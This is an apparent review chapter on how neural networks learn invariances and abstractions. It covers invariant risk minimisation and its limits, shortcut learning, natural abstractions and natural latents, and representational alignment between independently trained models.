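The evidence from large models is suggestive at best. GPT-3 correctly added up three kinds of stationery in three out of three trials but failed each time with the same numbers of farm animals. GPT-4 did not make this mistake. An image generator from March 2025 could draw a man's hand with an extra thumb but could not do the same for an ape's. Gaps in the training data could also explain these errors. Studies of internal mechanisms are more relevant. Kumar and colleagues cite work on a network trained to predict moves in the board game Othello. The network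 tracked the board with many narrow rules for particular squares instead of the general rules of the game. They acknowledge that more data might unify such rules, but they do not know whether it does.

The cause is also unclear. Evolution alone does not explain the tidy networks, because when earlier researchers ran the same algorithm with a Picbreeder picture as a fixed target, it produced more bloated ones. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) point instead to the wiring and the number of layers. They repeatedly removed units that duplicated others and retrained the rest, which cut one network from 5,477 weights to 343 and left internal pictures with much clearer symmetry. Three standard pruning methods did not do this at the same size, and the effect peaked at a different depth for each picture. They score a network by the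 share of its weights that can change slightly while an image-reading model still recognises the object, but a weight that does nothing would also pass.

*Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) tests a practical consequence by repeatedly retraining networks on one region of a picture and measuring the damage to the rest. It reports that the evolved kind of representation resists this damage better. But the evolved networks had specialised wiring and mixed types of unit, while the network trained from scratch had eight uniform layers and about 29,000 weights, so comparing those two alone cannot separate the effects of representation and architecture.

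## Invariance across environments

The methods described so far start from a transformation that the designer can specify, such as a rotation or a change of colour. Many irrelevant differences, such as whether the background behind a cow is a pasture or a beach, cannot be written as a group of transformations. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) proposes learning these unknown invariances from data collected in several environments, such as different countries, hospitals or years. Invariance here means that the statistical relation between a feature and the label is the same in every environment, rather than that a network gives the same output for two versions of one input.

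### Shortcuts

Arjovsky and colleagues imagine a network trained on photographs that mostly show cows in green pastures and camels in deserts. The network can label nearly all of them correctly by the colour of the landscape, but then mislabel a cow on a beach. A rule that relies on a spurious feature, such as the landscape, is called a shortcut.

*Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018) found that algorithms for recognising animals did poorly at new locations. Its photographs come from twenty camera traps, which are fixed cameras triggered by an animal's heat or movement. The background hardly changes between pictures from one camera, so researchers can test whether a network trained at some locations recognises animals at others. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) later included these photographs in a benchmark and reported that an ordinarily trained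 network correctly identified 47.2% of the animals at locations left out of training. *WildIng* (2026) still uses the collection, together with pictures from the Serengeti, to test wildlife models across regions.

Texture can also be a shortcut. Arjovsky and colleagues cite evidence from 2018 that networks trained on ImageNet are biased towards texture, and that a stronger bias towards shape makes them more accurate and robust.

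Networks may learn shortcuts partly because gradient descent tends to find solutions with small weights. In one example from Arjovsky and colleagues, computing the label from its cause takes weights of about a million, while computing it from one of its effects takes weights of about a millionth. With fewer examples than weights, either solution can fit the training data. Training then tends to find the one that uses the effect, even though the effect's relation to the label changes between environments.

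### The causal argument

A small example shows why causes should generalise better than effects. Suppose a cause X₁ produces the label Y, which produces an effect X₂:

X₁ = noise with variance σ²
Y = X₁ + noise with variance σ²
X₂ = Y + noise with variance 1

In one environment σ² is 10, and in another it is 20. The table gives the weights of the best linear predictor of Y in each.

| Features used | σ² = 10 | σ² = 20 |
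|---|---|---|
| X₁ | 1 | 1 |
| X₂ | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| X₁ and X₂ | 0.09 and 0.91 | 0.05 and 0.95 |

Only the predictor that uses just the cause has the same weight in both environments. It is less accurate than the one that uses both features, but safer. If a new environment fixes X₂ at 1,000, the predictor with weights 0.09 and 0.91 is wrong by about 900, while the one that uses X₁ alone works as before.

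The general argument has four premises:

1. The average label, given its direct causes, is the same in every environment.
2. The relation between the label and every other feature changes between environments.
3. A relation that holds in all the training environments also holds where people will use the model.
4. The learner can extract the causes from raw inputs such as pixels.

If these assumptions are all true, a learner can find a predictor that is optimal in every environment and uses only the direct causes of the label. Arjovsky and colleagues add that this predictor has the lowest possible worst-case error. A predictor that ignores all features can also be invariant, so the learner has to look for low error as well as invariance.

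The premise about causes is doubtful when the label produces the input. A writer first decides on a digit and then draws it, so the relation between pixels and digit can change from one writer to another. Arjovsky and colleagues reply that in most labelled datasets people look at a picture and then write the label, which makes the picture the cause. But if annotators everywhere follow the same rule, the relation between the whole picture and the label is already stable, and Arjovsky and colleagues concede that ordinary training then has a good chance of succeeding. They expect invariance to help more when the label comes from another source, such as a biopsy used to label an X-ray.

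An invariant feature also need not be a cause of the label. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, analyse a model in which the label produces both stable and unstable features, and note that the stable ones could equally well be causes of the label. Invariance across environments can therefore identify features that generalise without revealing the direction of causation.

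The premise that spurious relations change between environments fails if the training environments are too similar. If 90% of the cows stand on grass in both countries, a model cannot learn from the data that grass is spurious. The standard practice of shuffling all the data together destroys the information about any difference between environments.

A relation that is invariant across very many training environments may still fail in others. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) prove this in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* for a family of environments that changes continuously with a number between 0 and 1. A learner that sees every environment from 0 to 1/4 can find a relation that is invariant there but fails in the rest.

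### The exact condition and the practical penalty

Invariant risk minimisation, or IRM, looks for a representation on which one and the same classifier is optimal in every training environment. Let Φ be the representation, w the classifier that turns it into a prediction, and Rᵉ the average loss in environment e. The method minimises

Σₑ Rᵉ(w∘Φ), on the condition that, for every training environment e, no other classifier w̄ makes Rᵉ(w̄∘Φ) smaller.

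With squared error or the usual classification loss, such a classifier exists exactly when the average label for a given representation, E[Y | Φ(X) = h], is the same in every training environment where h occurs. The distribution of the representation may still differ between environments, since one country may have more cows. Some older methods force these distributions to match, which would fail in the example with X₁ and X₂ because the cause varies more in the second environment.

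The exact condition is hard to use, because checking each candidate Φ requires finding the best classifier in every environment. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore replace it with a penalty and minimise

Σₑ [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ (d/dw Rᵉ(w·Φ) at w = 1)² ].

Here Φ makes the whole prediction and w is a single number that multiplies it. If scaling all the predictions slightly up or down would lower the loss in some environment, the derivative of that loss with respect to w is not zero and the penalty is positive. The constant λ sets how much weight invariance gets relative to accuracy.

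### Coloured digits

Arjovsky and colleagues tested the penalty on coloured handwritten digits. The label is 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9, but they flipped it at random for a quarter of the images. They then coloured each image red for label 1 and green for label 0, but swapped the colours for 20% of the images in one training environment, 10% in the other and 90% in the test environment.

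The shape of the digit therefore predicts the label correctly 75% of the time in every environment. Colour predicts it correctly 80% and 90% of the time in the two training environments, but only 10% in the test environment. The exact condition excludes colour, because the probability that a red image has label 1 is about 0.8 in one training environment and 0.9 in the other. For a digit from 5 to 9, the probability of label 1 is 0.75 in both. Training for the worst of the two environments would not be enough, because colour predicts the label better than shape in each of them.

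| Method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM penalty | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible without colour | 75% | 75% |

The ordinary network relied mainly on colour. With the penalty, the network came within about six points of one that never saw colour. However, the comparison with ordinary training favours IRM because, as Kamath and colleagues point out, the penalty's settings in the original experiment were chosen partly by accuracy in the test environment, and ordinary training was not tuned in the same way.

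### How many environments are enough?

The coloured digits have only one unstable feature. Rosenfeld and colleagues study a model with many, in which the input is a linear mixture of stable and unstable features. They prove that IRM finds the best invariant predictor if there are more training environments than unstable dimensions. With fewer environments, the solution relies on unstable features.

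IRM can rely on unstable features even when their relation to the label changes between environments. Suppose there are two environments and two unstable features. In the first environment, feature A averages 2 for positive examples and −2 for negative ones, while feature B averages 1 and −1. In the second, the two features swap these values. Each feature's relation to the label has changed, but their sum averages 3 and −3 in both environments. If the noise is the same throughout, the sum satisfies the exact condition, and IRM will use it because it carries extra information about the label. This will make the predictor less accurate in an environment where both features' averages have changed sign. A third environment in which A and B both average 2 and −2 would show that the sum is unstable, since it averages 4 and −4 there. Photographs probably have far more unstable features than there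 are environments available for training.

For nonlinear features, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that uses only the stable features on inputs close to the training environments and all the features elsewhere. The share of training data on which it differs from the ideal predictor shrinks exponentially with the number of unstable dimensions, so its IRM penalty is close to zero. But in an environment far enough from the training ones, it behaves like an ordinarily trained predictor on nearly every input, and it is almost always wrong if the unstable correlations are reversed there. The IRM objective therefore does not rule out such a predictor, though the proof does not show that gradient descent would find one.

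Kamath and colleagues show that almost any two environments are enough for the exact condition if inputs and labels can take only finitely many values and the probabilities vary with the environment in a sufficiently regular way. This is compatible with the threshold that Rosenfeld and colleagues found. Finitely many inputs can be grouped into representations in only finitely many ways, so a spurious match between environments is unlikely. With continuous features, a learner has infinitely many combinations to choose from and can pick one that happens to match, such as the sum of A and B. For continuous inputs, Kamath and colleagues also need infinitely many training environments.

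### The penalty can accept what the condition rejects

The practical penalty is weaker than the exact condition, even with unlimited data. Kamath and colleagues show this with a simplified version of the coloured digits in which the label, the digit and the colour are each either +1 or −1. The digit differs from the label 10% of the time. The colour differs from the label 20% and 25% of the time in the two training environments, and 90% of the time in the test environment. Unlike in the original experiment, the digit predicts the label better than the colour does in training.

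The table shows what each method predicts when the digit indicates +1, and its squared-error loss in the test environment. Always predicting 0 gives a loss of 0.50.

| Method | Colour agrees | Colour disagrees | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact condition | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18 |
| Ordinary training | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.28 |
| Penalty with very large λ | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.38 |

The penalty makes the predictor depend more on colour than ordinary training does. For squared error, the derivative in each environment is the average of Φ(Φ − Y) over all inputs. It can be zero because errors on images whose colour agrees with the digit cancel errors on images whose colour disagrees. The exact condition applies to each predicted value separately, so these errors cannot cancel. When digit and colour both indicate +1, the average label is 0.95 in one training environment and 0.93 in the other, so the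 predictor fails the condition. Adding more environments of the same kind does not help if colour is wrong less than 28% of the time in each.

The effect was milder in trained networks. On coloured digits with these proportions, Kamath and colleagues found that the penalty gave about the same test loss as ordinary training. With the original proportions, the penalty clearly did better.

Another difficulty is that a relation that is exactly invariant in the population is only approximately invariant in a finite sample. In one example, the digit's error rate is 25% in every environment, but 24.5%, 25.5% and 25.1% in the samples. With a very large λ, the method finds no useful invariant feature, so it always predicts 0. A smaller λ allows for these differences, but nobody has a principled way to choose it.

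Some researchers have replaced the penalty. *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) reports test losses of 0.64 and 0.29 for an alternative on two versions of the coloured digits, against 0.69 and 0.47 for IRM's penalty. The second improvement is substantial, but the first is small, since always answering "fifty-fifty" gives a loss of 0.69. Another method, V-REx, penalises differences in loss between environments. *Invariant Gradient Alignment for Robust Reasoning Distillation* (Cheng et al., 2026) describes it as more stable in practice. Rosenfeld and colleagues show that their negative results also apply to this kind of alternative.

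### Well-tuned ordinary training

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz asked whether specialised methods help on more realistic tasks. They compared ordinary training with eight alternatives on seven image collections, each divided into several environments, or "domains" in this literature. The collections included coloured digits, rotated digits, the camera-trap photographs, and sets that mix photographs with drawings or cartoons. In each test they held out one domain and trained on the rest. They gave every method the same network, data augmentation and number of tuning attempts, and trained 45,900 networks in all.

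When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose each method's settings by accuracy on held-back images from the training domains, ordinary training averaged 67.0% and IRM 66.0%. The best method, which matches the mean and covariance of the features across domains, averaged 67.2%. On the camera-trap photographs, IRM scored 47.9% and ordinary training 47.2%, a difference within the margin of error. No method beat the average of ordinary training by more than a point under any of the three ways of choosing settings. They suspect that earlier papers used weak baselines. Their own baseline used a larger network, stronger augmentation and careful tuning.

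According to Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, however, the coloured digits are the only one of the benchmark's seven collections in which the relation between image and label changes from one domain to another. In the other six, mostly the appearance of the images changes, so they do not directly test IRM's main purpose. On the coloured digits, IRM scored 70.2% and ordinary training 58.5% when the settings were chosen with data from the test domain, but 51.8% and 52.0% when they were chosen with data from the training domains. The penalty can therefore remove the influence of colour, but accuracy on the training domains cannot be used to identify the settings that do so, because relying on colour raises that accuracy. For this reason, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a method is incomplete unless it specifies how to choose its settings.

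Augmentation can also remove a spurious feature, as Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note, but only if the designer knows or guesses which feature to alter. For example, turning the coloured digits grey would solve that task.

### Pretrained models and misleading cues

Large pretrained models learn from much more varied data, which might break many spurious correlations. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models that answer questions about images still rely on such correlations. The researchers started with 11,225 questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly and looked for errors caused by a misleading cue. In one example, a model concludes that it is raining because someone is holding an umbrella, although the sun is shining. GPT-4o proposed the cues and human annotators checked them. The researchers then generated images with and without each cue, and kept 124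 cases in which the cue lowered the accuracy of at least one of three models by 30 points or more.

The best of 15 models answered 37.9% of the questions correctly on the original images for these cases, below the 40.7% expected from random guessing. The models scored between 64% and 85% on ordinary questions from the same sources. The low scores are hard to interpret because GPT-4o had already got every one of the selected questions wrong. GPT-4o scored 47% on the generated pictures with a misleading cue, compared with 83% on ordinary questions, but the researchers had also selected those cases for a large effect. The results show that models of that generation used such cues, but not how often. Human annotators confirmed a misleading cue in 194 of the 55,911 questions that GPT-4o originally answered, or about one in 290. This count excludes errors that GPT-4o did not itself attribute to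 a cue.

The study also found that prompting three of the models to reason step by step had little consistent effect. Prompting them to look for misleading cues and disregard them helped more, raising GPT-4o's score on the original images from 16% to 42%. The largest gain came from further training. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, scored 35.2% on a held-out set of cues. Training on the original images for other cues raised this to 45.6%, and training on the generated pictures raised it to 78.4%. Because the test cues were held out, this gain shows that the model had learned more than a list of cues to avoid.

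Unlike IRM, which relies on differences between environments, this training relies on people to identify examples of spurious features. It also lowered the model's overall performance by 14%. Yang and colleagues conclude that models get part of their ordinary accuracy from shortcuts. An umbrella often means rain, so a model that learns to ignore umbrellas loses a cue that is usually right.

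## What makes an abstraction natural

In the methods described so far, people specified much of what a network should ignore. People form most of their own concepts with far less help. A child can learn the word "dog" from a handful of examples, without being given a list of the transformations that turn one dog into another. Some researchers try to explain this by asking which summaries of the world would be useful to almost any learner.

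### What stays relevant at a distance

A litre of air contains more than 10^22 molecules, each with its own position and velocity. Its pressure and temperature are enough to predict how hard it pushes on a piston or whether it will warm a spoon. The path of a single molecule does not help, because collisions change it billions of times a second and its effect is negligible compared with that of all the others. John Wentworth, who has developed this idea since about 2020, describes abstraction as summarising whatever information in one chunk of the world is relevant "far away".

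The telephone theorem explains why such a summary can leave out so much. *Natural Abstractions* (Erik Jenner, Leon Lang and Lawrence Chan, 2023), a critical review of Wentworth's work, gives a formal proof. The theorem applies to a chain in which each stage depends only on the one before. Information about the first stage can only decrease or stay the same along the chain, and in the limit only perfectly conserved information remains. If each stage copies a yes-or-no message with a 10% chance of error, the message after 20 stages is right 50.6% of the time, barely better than a guess. The total energy of an isolated gas, by contrast, stays the same over time.

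Describing a gas by its temperature and pressure differs from invariance under a group, where the designer knows the transformations in advance. Swapping two identical molecules is a symmetry of this kind, but ignoring their order still leaves a list of 10^22 positions and velocities. Temperature and pressure group together far more states. A designer could define the set of all rearrangements that preserve temperature and pressure, but only after discovering that these are the quantities to preserve.

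### The natural abstraction hypothesis

Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis combines three claims, and different evidence would count against each.

| Claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| For most systems, a summary with few dimensions holds nearly everything relevant far away. | In realistic simulations, predicting distant effects takes almost as many numbers as describing the whole system. |
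| Many kinds of learner converge on these summaries. | Systems that predict the same environment equally well use summaries that cannot be translated into each other. |
| Most human concepts are among these summaries. | Learners without human instincts or human data fail to form ordinary human concepts, even after observing the things that the concepts describe. |

Jenner and colleagues divide the claim about convergence further. Learners might use different subsets of a common stock of abstractions. For example, someone who has never seen snow has no concept of it. The hypothesis then requires that a general learner can acquire the missing concept once it becomes relevant. It also requires the stock to be roughly discrete. One system could track a gear's rotation speed and its temperature, while another tracked only a weighted sum of the two. If every weighting were equally useful, learners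 could differ by any amount and would have no definite concept to share.

Jenner and colleagues found that the theorems available in 2023 did not prove that the summaries have few dimensions, that they are discrete, or that learners converge on them. They think intuition, examples and experiments are better evidence for these claims. A later theorem covers a narrower form of convergence by giving conditions under which one learner's concept must be recoverable from another's.

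### Natural latents

That theorem comes from Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*. They consider a system with observed parts X₁, …, Xₙ, such as separate regions of a gas, and a latent variable Λ. The latent is natural if it meets two conditions:

1. Mediation: the parts are independent once Λ is known. For two parts, P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ).
2. Redundancy: each part alone determines Λ, so Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) and so on.

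A weaker form of redundancy requires only that one can recover Λ when any one part is missing. When there are only two parts, the weaker and stronger forms are the same, because removing one part leaves the other.

The informal essay *Natural Latents: The Concepts* gives an exact example. Alice draws random green and purple lines. Bob copies her green lines and adds purple ones of his own. The green lines are a natural latent because they appear in full in both pictures (redundancy) and, once they are known, neither picture reveals anything more about the other (mediation). Adding Alice's purple lines to the latent would break redundancy, because Bob's picture does not show them. Leaving out some of the green lines would break mediation.

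For a gas near equilibrium, temperature and pressure nearly meet both conditions. Any sizeable region gives nearly the same estimate of them, and once they are known, the molecules in distant regions are almost independent. The latent depends on which parts one compares. If two gas-filled pistons push against each other, they settle at the same pressure but may keep different temperatures, so only pressure is natural across the two.

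### A coin of unknown bias

Suppose a coin's bias, its probability of landing heads, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Tosses are independent once the bias is known, so the bias satisfies mediation exactly. But with three tosses as the parts, it fails redundancy, because the bias can't be estimated well from one or two tosses. No other latent works well either. Any such latent would have to be recoverable from the first toss, so it could be little more than the result of that toss. That result fails redundancy, because if the second toss is heads, the first is heads with probability only 2/3. It also fails mediation, because when the first toss is heads, learning that the third is heads too raises the probability that the second is heads from 2/3 to 3/4.

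Longer runs do better. If the parts are two runs of 1,000 tosses, each gives almost the same estimate of the bias, which is why *Natural Latents: The Concepts* treats the bias as a natural latent in a similar case with two runs of 500. But a finite run never determines the bias exactly, so the latent has to be a rounded value. In the table, the latent is the band in which the bias falls, and all bands have equal width. The amounts are in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss.

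| Number of bands | Uncertainty about the band after one run | Information the two runs still share once the band is known |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.04 | 2.9 |
| 10 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| 20 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

With two bands, the latent is nearly redundant but mediates poorly, because both runs contain much more detail about the bias than which half it lies in. Narrower bands improve mediation but reduce redundancy. More tosses do not remove this trade-off, because they make finer bands distinguishable but also make the two runs share finer detail about the bias.

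Under the weaker form of redundancy, each of 1,000 tosses can count as a separate part. Leaving one out loses less than a thousandth of a bit of information about the bias. But the proven error bound grows with the number of parts, so Wentworth and Lorell recommend grouping the tosses into two halves.

### When one agent's concept is a function of another's

The translation theorem concerns two agents, Alice and Bob, who assign the same probabilities to the observations X₁ and X₂ but may explain them with different latents. Both latents must satisfy mediation, so each accounts for everything that connects X₁ and X₂. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice can be sure her latent A is a function of Bob's latent B, whatever B is, exactly when A is natural.

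First suppose that A is natural, so A = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂). Given any value of Bob's latent B, X₁ and X₂ are independent by mediation, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too. But they are always equal, and independent quantities that are always equal must be constant. (If each took one value 90% of the time and another value 10% of the time, they would agree in only 82% of cases.) So B determines A.

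For the converse, suppose A is a function of every latent Bob could choose. Bob could choose X₁, since X₁ and X₂ are independent given X₁, and he could choose X₂ for the same reason. So A must be a function of X₁ alone and also of X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition.

If both agents use natural latents, each latent is a function of the other, so they carry the same information. The first half of the proof uses only the redundancy of A and the mediation of B. A constant is also redundant, so it is always translatable, but it carries no information. Mediation requires Alice's latent to contain all the information that connects the parts.

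The theorem bears on an old dispute in statistics about whether latent variables are real. *Cognitive Constructivism and the Epistemic Significance of Sharp Statistical Hypotheses* (2010) quotes Brian Everitt's 1984 warning that investigators name the latent variables in their models and then treat them as real. On his view, "verbal ability" is only shorthand for correlations between test scores. A natural latent is also a summary of observations, but a less arbitrary one, because every model that fully explains how the parts are related must contain the same information.

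In the approximate version, let ε_med be the information that X₁ and X₂ still share once Bob's latent is known, and ε_red the largest uncertainty about Alice's latent that remains after seeing one part. Given Bob's latent, the uncertainty about Alice's is then at most

ε_med + 2ε_red.

Wentworth and Lorell work this out for two runs of 1,000 tosses. Alice's latent is whichever side came up more often in the first run, and Bob's is the coin's bias. Bob's latent mediates exactly, so ε_med = 0. The second run leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about Alice's latent, mostly from coins that are almost fair. The bound is therefore about 0.12 bits. The actual uncertainty about Alice's latent given the bias is about 0.04 bits, so the bound holds but is about three times the actual value.

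These are averages over the situations the agents expect to meet. If a yes-or-no concept disagrees with its translation in 1% of cases, the remaining uncertainty is at most about 0.08 bits. This bound does not depend on which cases those are or how much they matter.

### Different cultures, different sciences

People disagree about abstractions, which may seem odd if abstractions are natural. Some traditional Pacific navigators track their progress by picturing a third island and following its bearing against the stars. Western anthropologists at first thought this island was an emergency refuge. Defenders of the hypothesis reply that navigators everywhere choose from a set of abstractions fixed by the environment, and that tools and tasks affect only which ones they choose. The anthropologists eventually understood the method, which supports the claim that people can learn one another's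 concepts but does not show that two groups would form the same concepts independently. The reply also makes the hypothesis harder to refute, because any difference between cultures can be attributed to different choices from the same set.

Wentworth and Lorell argue that natural latents should survive when one scientific theory replaces another. If the old theory correctly predicts two parts of the world, and the new theory explains everything that connects them, then the old theory's natural latents must be functions of the new theory's latents. This gives scientists a possible test of which concepts will last, but it applies only to concepts that meet these conditions.

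*Natural Latents: The Concepts* argues that an outside observer could learn the laws from many different groups of people, because police officers, courts and citizens all act on roughly the same laws. Although people seem to simply invent laws, they can change them only by changing the behaviour of many others, not by redescribing the same behaviour.

### Relevance depends on goals

Jenner and colleagues give the usual argument that relevance depends less on a learner's goals than it seems to, because physics determines which summaries exist and goals determine only which of those the learner tracks. Their example is a mouse fleeing from a cat. The mouse needs to know where the cat is and which way it is moving, but not how each of the cat's hairs moves, because the mouse could not predict any effect the hairs have on it. The same would be true of an animal with quite different goals.

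The reply is weaker when "far away" has no obvious meaning. Jenner and colleagues point out that a gear's speed of rotation matters to someone standing a few feet away but not to someone in another galaxy. The telephone theorem describes the limit of infinite distance, but most useful concepts belong to some intermediate scale, which depends partly on the learner's interests. Goals also matter when even the smallest complete summary is too large to remember. The general properties of dogs include a genome of about 1.2 gigabytes, so anyone thinking about dogs has to leave out most of it.

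### Agreement on observations and parts

The translation theorem assumes that Alice and Bob already make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂. They can disagree about other things, but two agents with different senses might share few observations. They must also divide the world into the same parts, because Jenner and colleagues show that a different division can change the natural latent. Suppose two particles are always close together, either both near +10 or both near −10 on a line. You can tell which from either particle's position, so this information is redundant. Physicists also describe such a system by the midpoint between the particles and the distance between them. If these vary independently, they share no information, and the natural latent is a constant.

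*Natural Latents: The Concepts* predicts that many ways of dividing a system into well-separated regions will give about the same latent. That is plausible for a gas but less clear for dogs. A single dog may have three legs, so the essay uses random groups of dogs as the parts, each big enough to show what dogs are generally like. But forming such groups seems to require already knowing which animals are dogs.

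The essay answers that clustering algorithms resolve the same circular definition by repetition. They assign each animal to the nearest cluster, recompute the average of every cluster, and repeat until nothing changes, which usually leads to one of a few stable answers. The essay adds that the dog cluster appears whether one compares genomes, faces or barks. A commenter objects that choosing these features already requires some idea of what a dog is. Repetition resolves the circular definition, but the choice of features needs a separate argument.

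### When the conditions fail

Exact natural latents are rare, and even good approximations may be missing where one would expect them. One cannot tell from a single atom whether it belongs to a dog or a cat, so "this is a dog" is not redundant across atoms. A weaker condition is that the fact can still be recovered when any one atom is left out, but this is too easy to meet, because a dog remains recognisable after losing far more than that. A compromise proposed in the discussion below the essay is that most random samples of, say, 2% of the atoms should be enough. The obvious formalisation fails, because one can construct artificial systems in which any 2% of the parts reveal a fact but smaller samples reveal nothing. The reply describes this as an active research topic.

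Even a perfect natural latent may be useless, because the theorem guarantees that Alice's latent is a function of Bob's but not that anyone can compute that function in practice. Jenner and colleagues compare this with encryption, where an encrypted message can contain all the information in the original and still be practically impossible to decrypt. For people to understand a machine's concepts, the translation must be easy to compute, and the theory does not yet address whether it is.

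### Convergence without natural abstractions

*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, an essay from May 2026, makes a more modest proposal. It accepts that different learners often arrive at similar concepts, but attributes this to similar data and pressures on the learners rather than to the world alone. It compares this to convergent evolution. Sharks, dolphins and the extinct ichthyosaurs evolved similar shapes because they all had to swim fast through water. The shape also depended on having a backbone, and squid, which hunt in the same seas without one, look quite different.

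In this account, the most general reason for learners to share an abstraction is that it saves memory. An apple has roughly 10^25 degrees of freedom, but its position and momentum are enough for most purposes, so almost any learner with limited memory would treat it as one object. Other concepts depend on more specific conditions, such as the learner's size, its senses, or whether it trains on human data. The essay therefore predicts that aliens would share our arithmetic and geometry, but would probably share our concepts of "chair" or "money" only if they studied Earth.

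The two hypotheses differ most clearly over what happens under optimisation, the search for inputs that score as highly as possible on a learned concept. An ordinary image classifier agrees with people about photographs of apples, but a search can find a barely visible change to a photograph that makes the classifier confident it shows a toaster. The classifier's concept matches the human one on natural images but not on images chosen to exploit the difference. The essay contrasts this with work by Fort and colleagues, who trained classifiers on several resolutions of each image at once and required consistent answers across them. Attacks on these classifiers produced changes that people could interpret. To turn an elephant into a dinosaur, for example, the search coloured it green and added spikes. Requiring consistency across resolutions, a constraint much like the invariances described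 earlier, had brought the learned concept closer to the human one.

This evidence counts against the idea that data alone lead every learner to human concepts. It does not refute the translation theorem, because the ordinary classifier's concept of an apple may not have met the theorem's conditions. One commenter on the essay questions whether the two hypotheses differ much. If learners need to share only the pressures to predict well and to save time and memory, then nearly all learners share them, and convergence under those pressures is close to what Wentworth claimed.

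The difference would matter if AI systems acted on learned concepts of what is good, which some people hope will make them aligned by default. The approximate theorem allows two concepts to agree in almost all the cases the agents expect to encounter but disagree in rare ones. A system that searches hard for whatever scores highest on its own concept may end up in those rare cases.

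## Whether different networks learn the same representation

If most learners converge on the same abstractions, independently trained networks should represent the same inputs in similar ways. Researchers test this by comparing relations between inputs, such as whether both networks represent a cat as closer to a dog than to a lorry. They do not compare the numbers directly because one network may represent a photograph with 768 numbers and another with 4,096, and even two networks of the same size can store the same information along different directions. Representational alignment is the degree to which two networks represent the same pairs of inputs as similar.

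### Two ways to measure alignment

The mutual nearest-neighbour score counts shared neighbours. Give networks A and B the same n items, and let N_A(i) be the k items that A places closest to item i, and N_B(i) the k items that B places closest. The score is the average share of neighbours they have in common:

(1/n) Σᵢ |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k.

Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, uses the strength of every similarity. First subtract each network's average vector from all its vectors. Then let Kᵢⱼ be the inner product of A's vectors for items i and j, and Lᵢⱼ the inner product of B's. CKA is

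Σᵢⱼ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σᵢⱼ Kᵢⱼ² · Σᵢⱼ Lᵢⱼ²).

Both scores run from 0 to 1. In the table, three imaginary networks represent each of five items with a single number. In this simple case, CKA is the squared correlation between two rows.

| Network | Cat | Dog | Horse | Car | Lorry | Neighbour score with A (k = 2) | CKA with A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 2 | 8 | 13 | 15 | 0.9 | 0.97 |
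| C | 0 | 1 | 3 | 70 | 80 | 1 | 0.92 |

In A, the horse's two nearest neighbours are the dog and the cat. In B, they are the car and the dog, so the horse keeps one of its two neighbours. The other four items keep both, so the score is (1 + 1 + ½ + 1 + 1)/5 = 0.9. Two random lists would share k/(n − 1) of their neighbours on average, which is 0.5 here because there are so few items.

Rotating, reflecting, shifting or uniformly scaling a representation changes neither measure, but stretching it along one direction can change either. The neighbour score also stays the same as long as every item keeps the same nearest neighbours. C therefore matches A perfectly on neighbours, although the vehicles are much further from the animals in C than in A.

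### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks trained with different objectives, on different data and even different kinds of data, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things. In the analogy, the shadows are data such as photographs and sentences, and the real things are the events they record.

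Huh and colleagues compared 78 image networks and found that those that did well on more tasks were more aligned with one another. They then compared image networks with language models, using pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours among the captions matched an image network's neighbours among the pictures. The highest scores were about 0.16, meaning that about five in six neighbours differed. Chance is about 0.01 with ten neighbours and 1,024 pairs, so this is clear evidence of some agreement. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining mismatch is noise or a real difference.

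"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" suggests three causes of convergence. Each additional task leaves fewer representations that suit all the tasks. Larger networks are more likely to be able to express the best representation, if there is one. A preference for simple functions would lead large networks to similar solutions even though they could fit the data in many ways. The paper compared existing models, so its results do not show how much each cause contributes.

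To connect convergence with reality, Huh and colleagues analyse an idealised contrastive learner, which learns to tell observations that occur close together in time from unrelated ones. At its optimum, the inner product of two representations is

log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) ] + constant,

where P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur together. Suppose every event in the world produces exactly one picture and one sentence, and each picture or sentence identifies its event. Two events that occur together four times as often as chance would predict then add log 4 to the inner product in both the image network and the language network. The two networks agree on all inner products up to a constant, and therefore on all distances.

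Real pictures and captions do not match one to one. No picture conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech", for example, and most captions leave out most of the picture. Huh and colleagues found that alignment rose when they used more detailed captions, as the argument implies it should.

### Correcting for chance

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that larger networks can get higher alignment scores even when their representations are unrelated.

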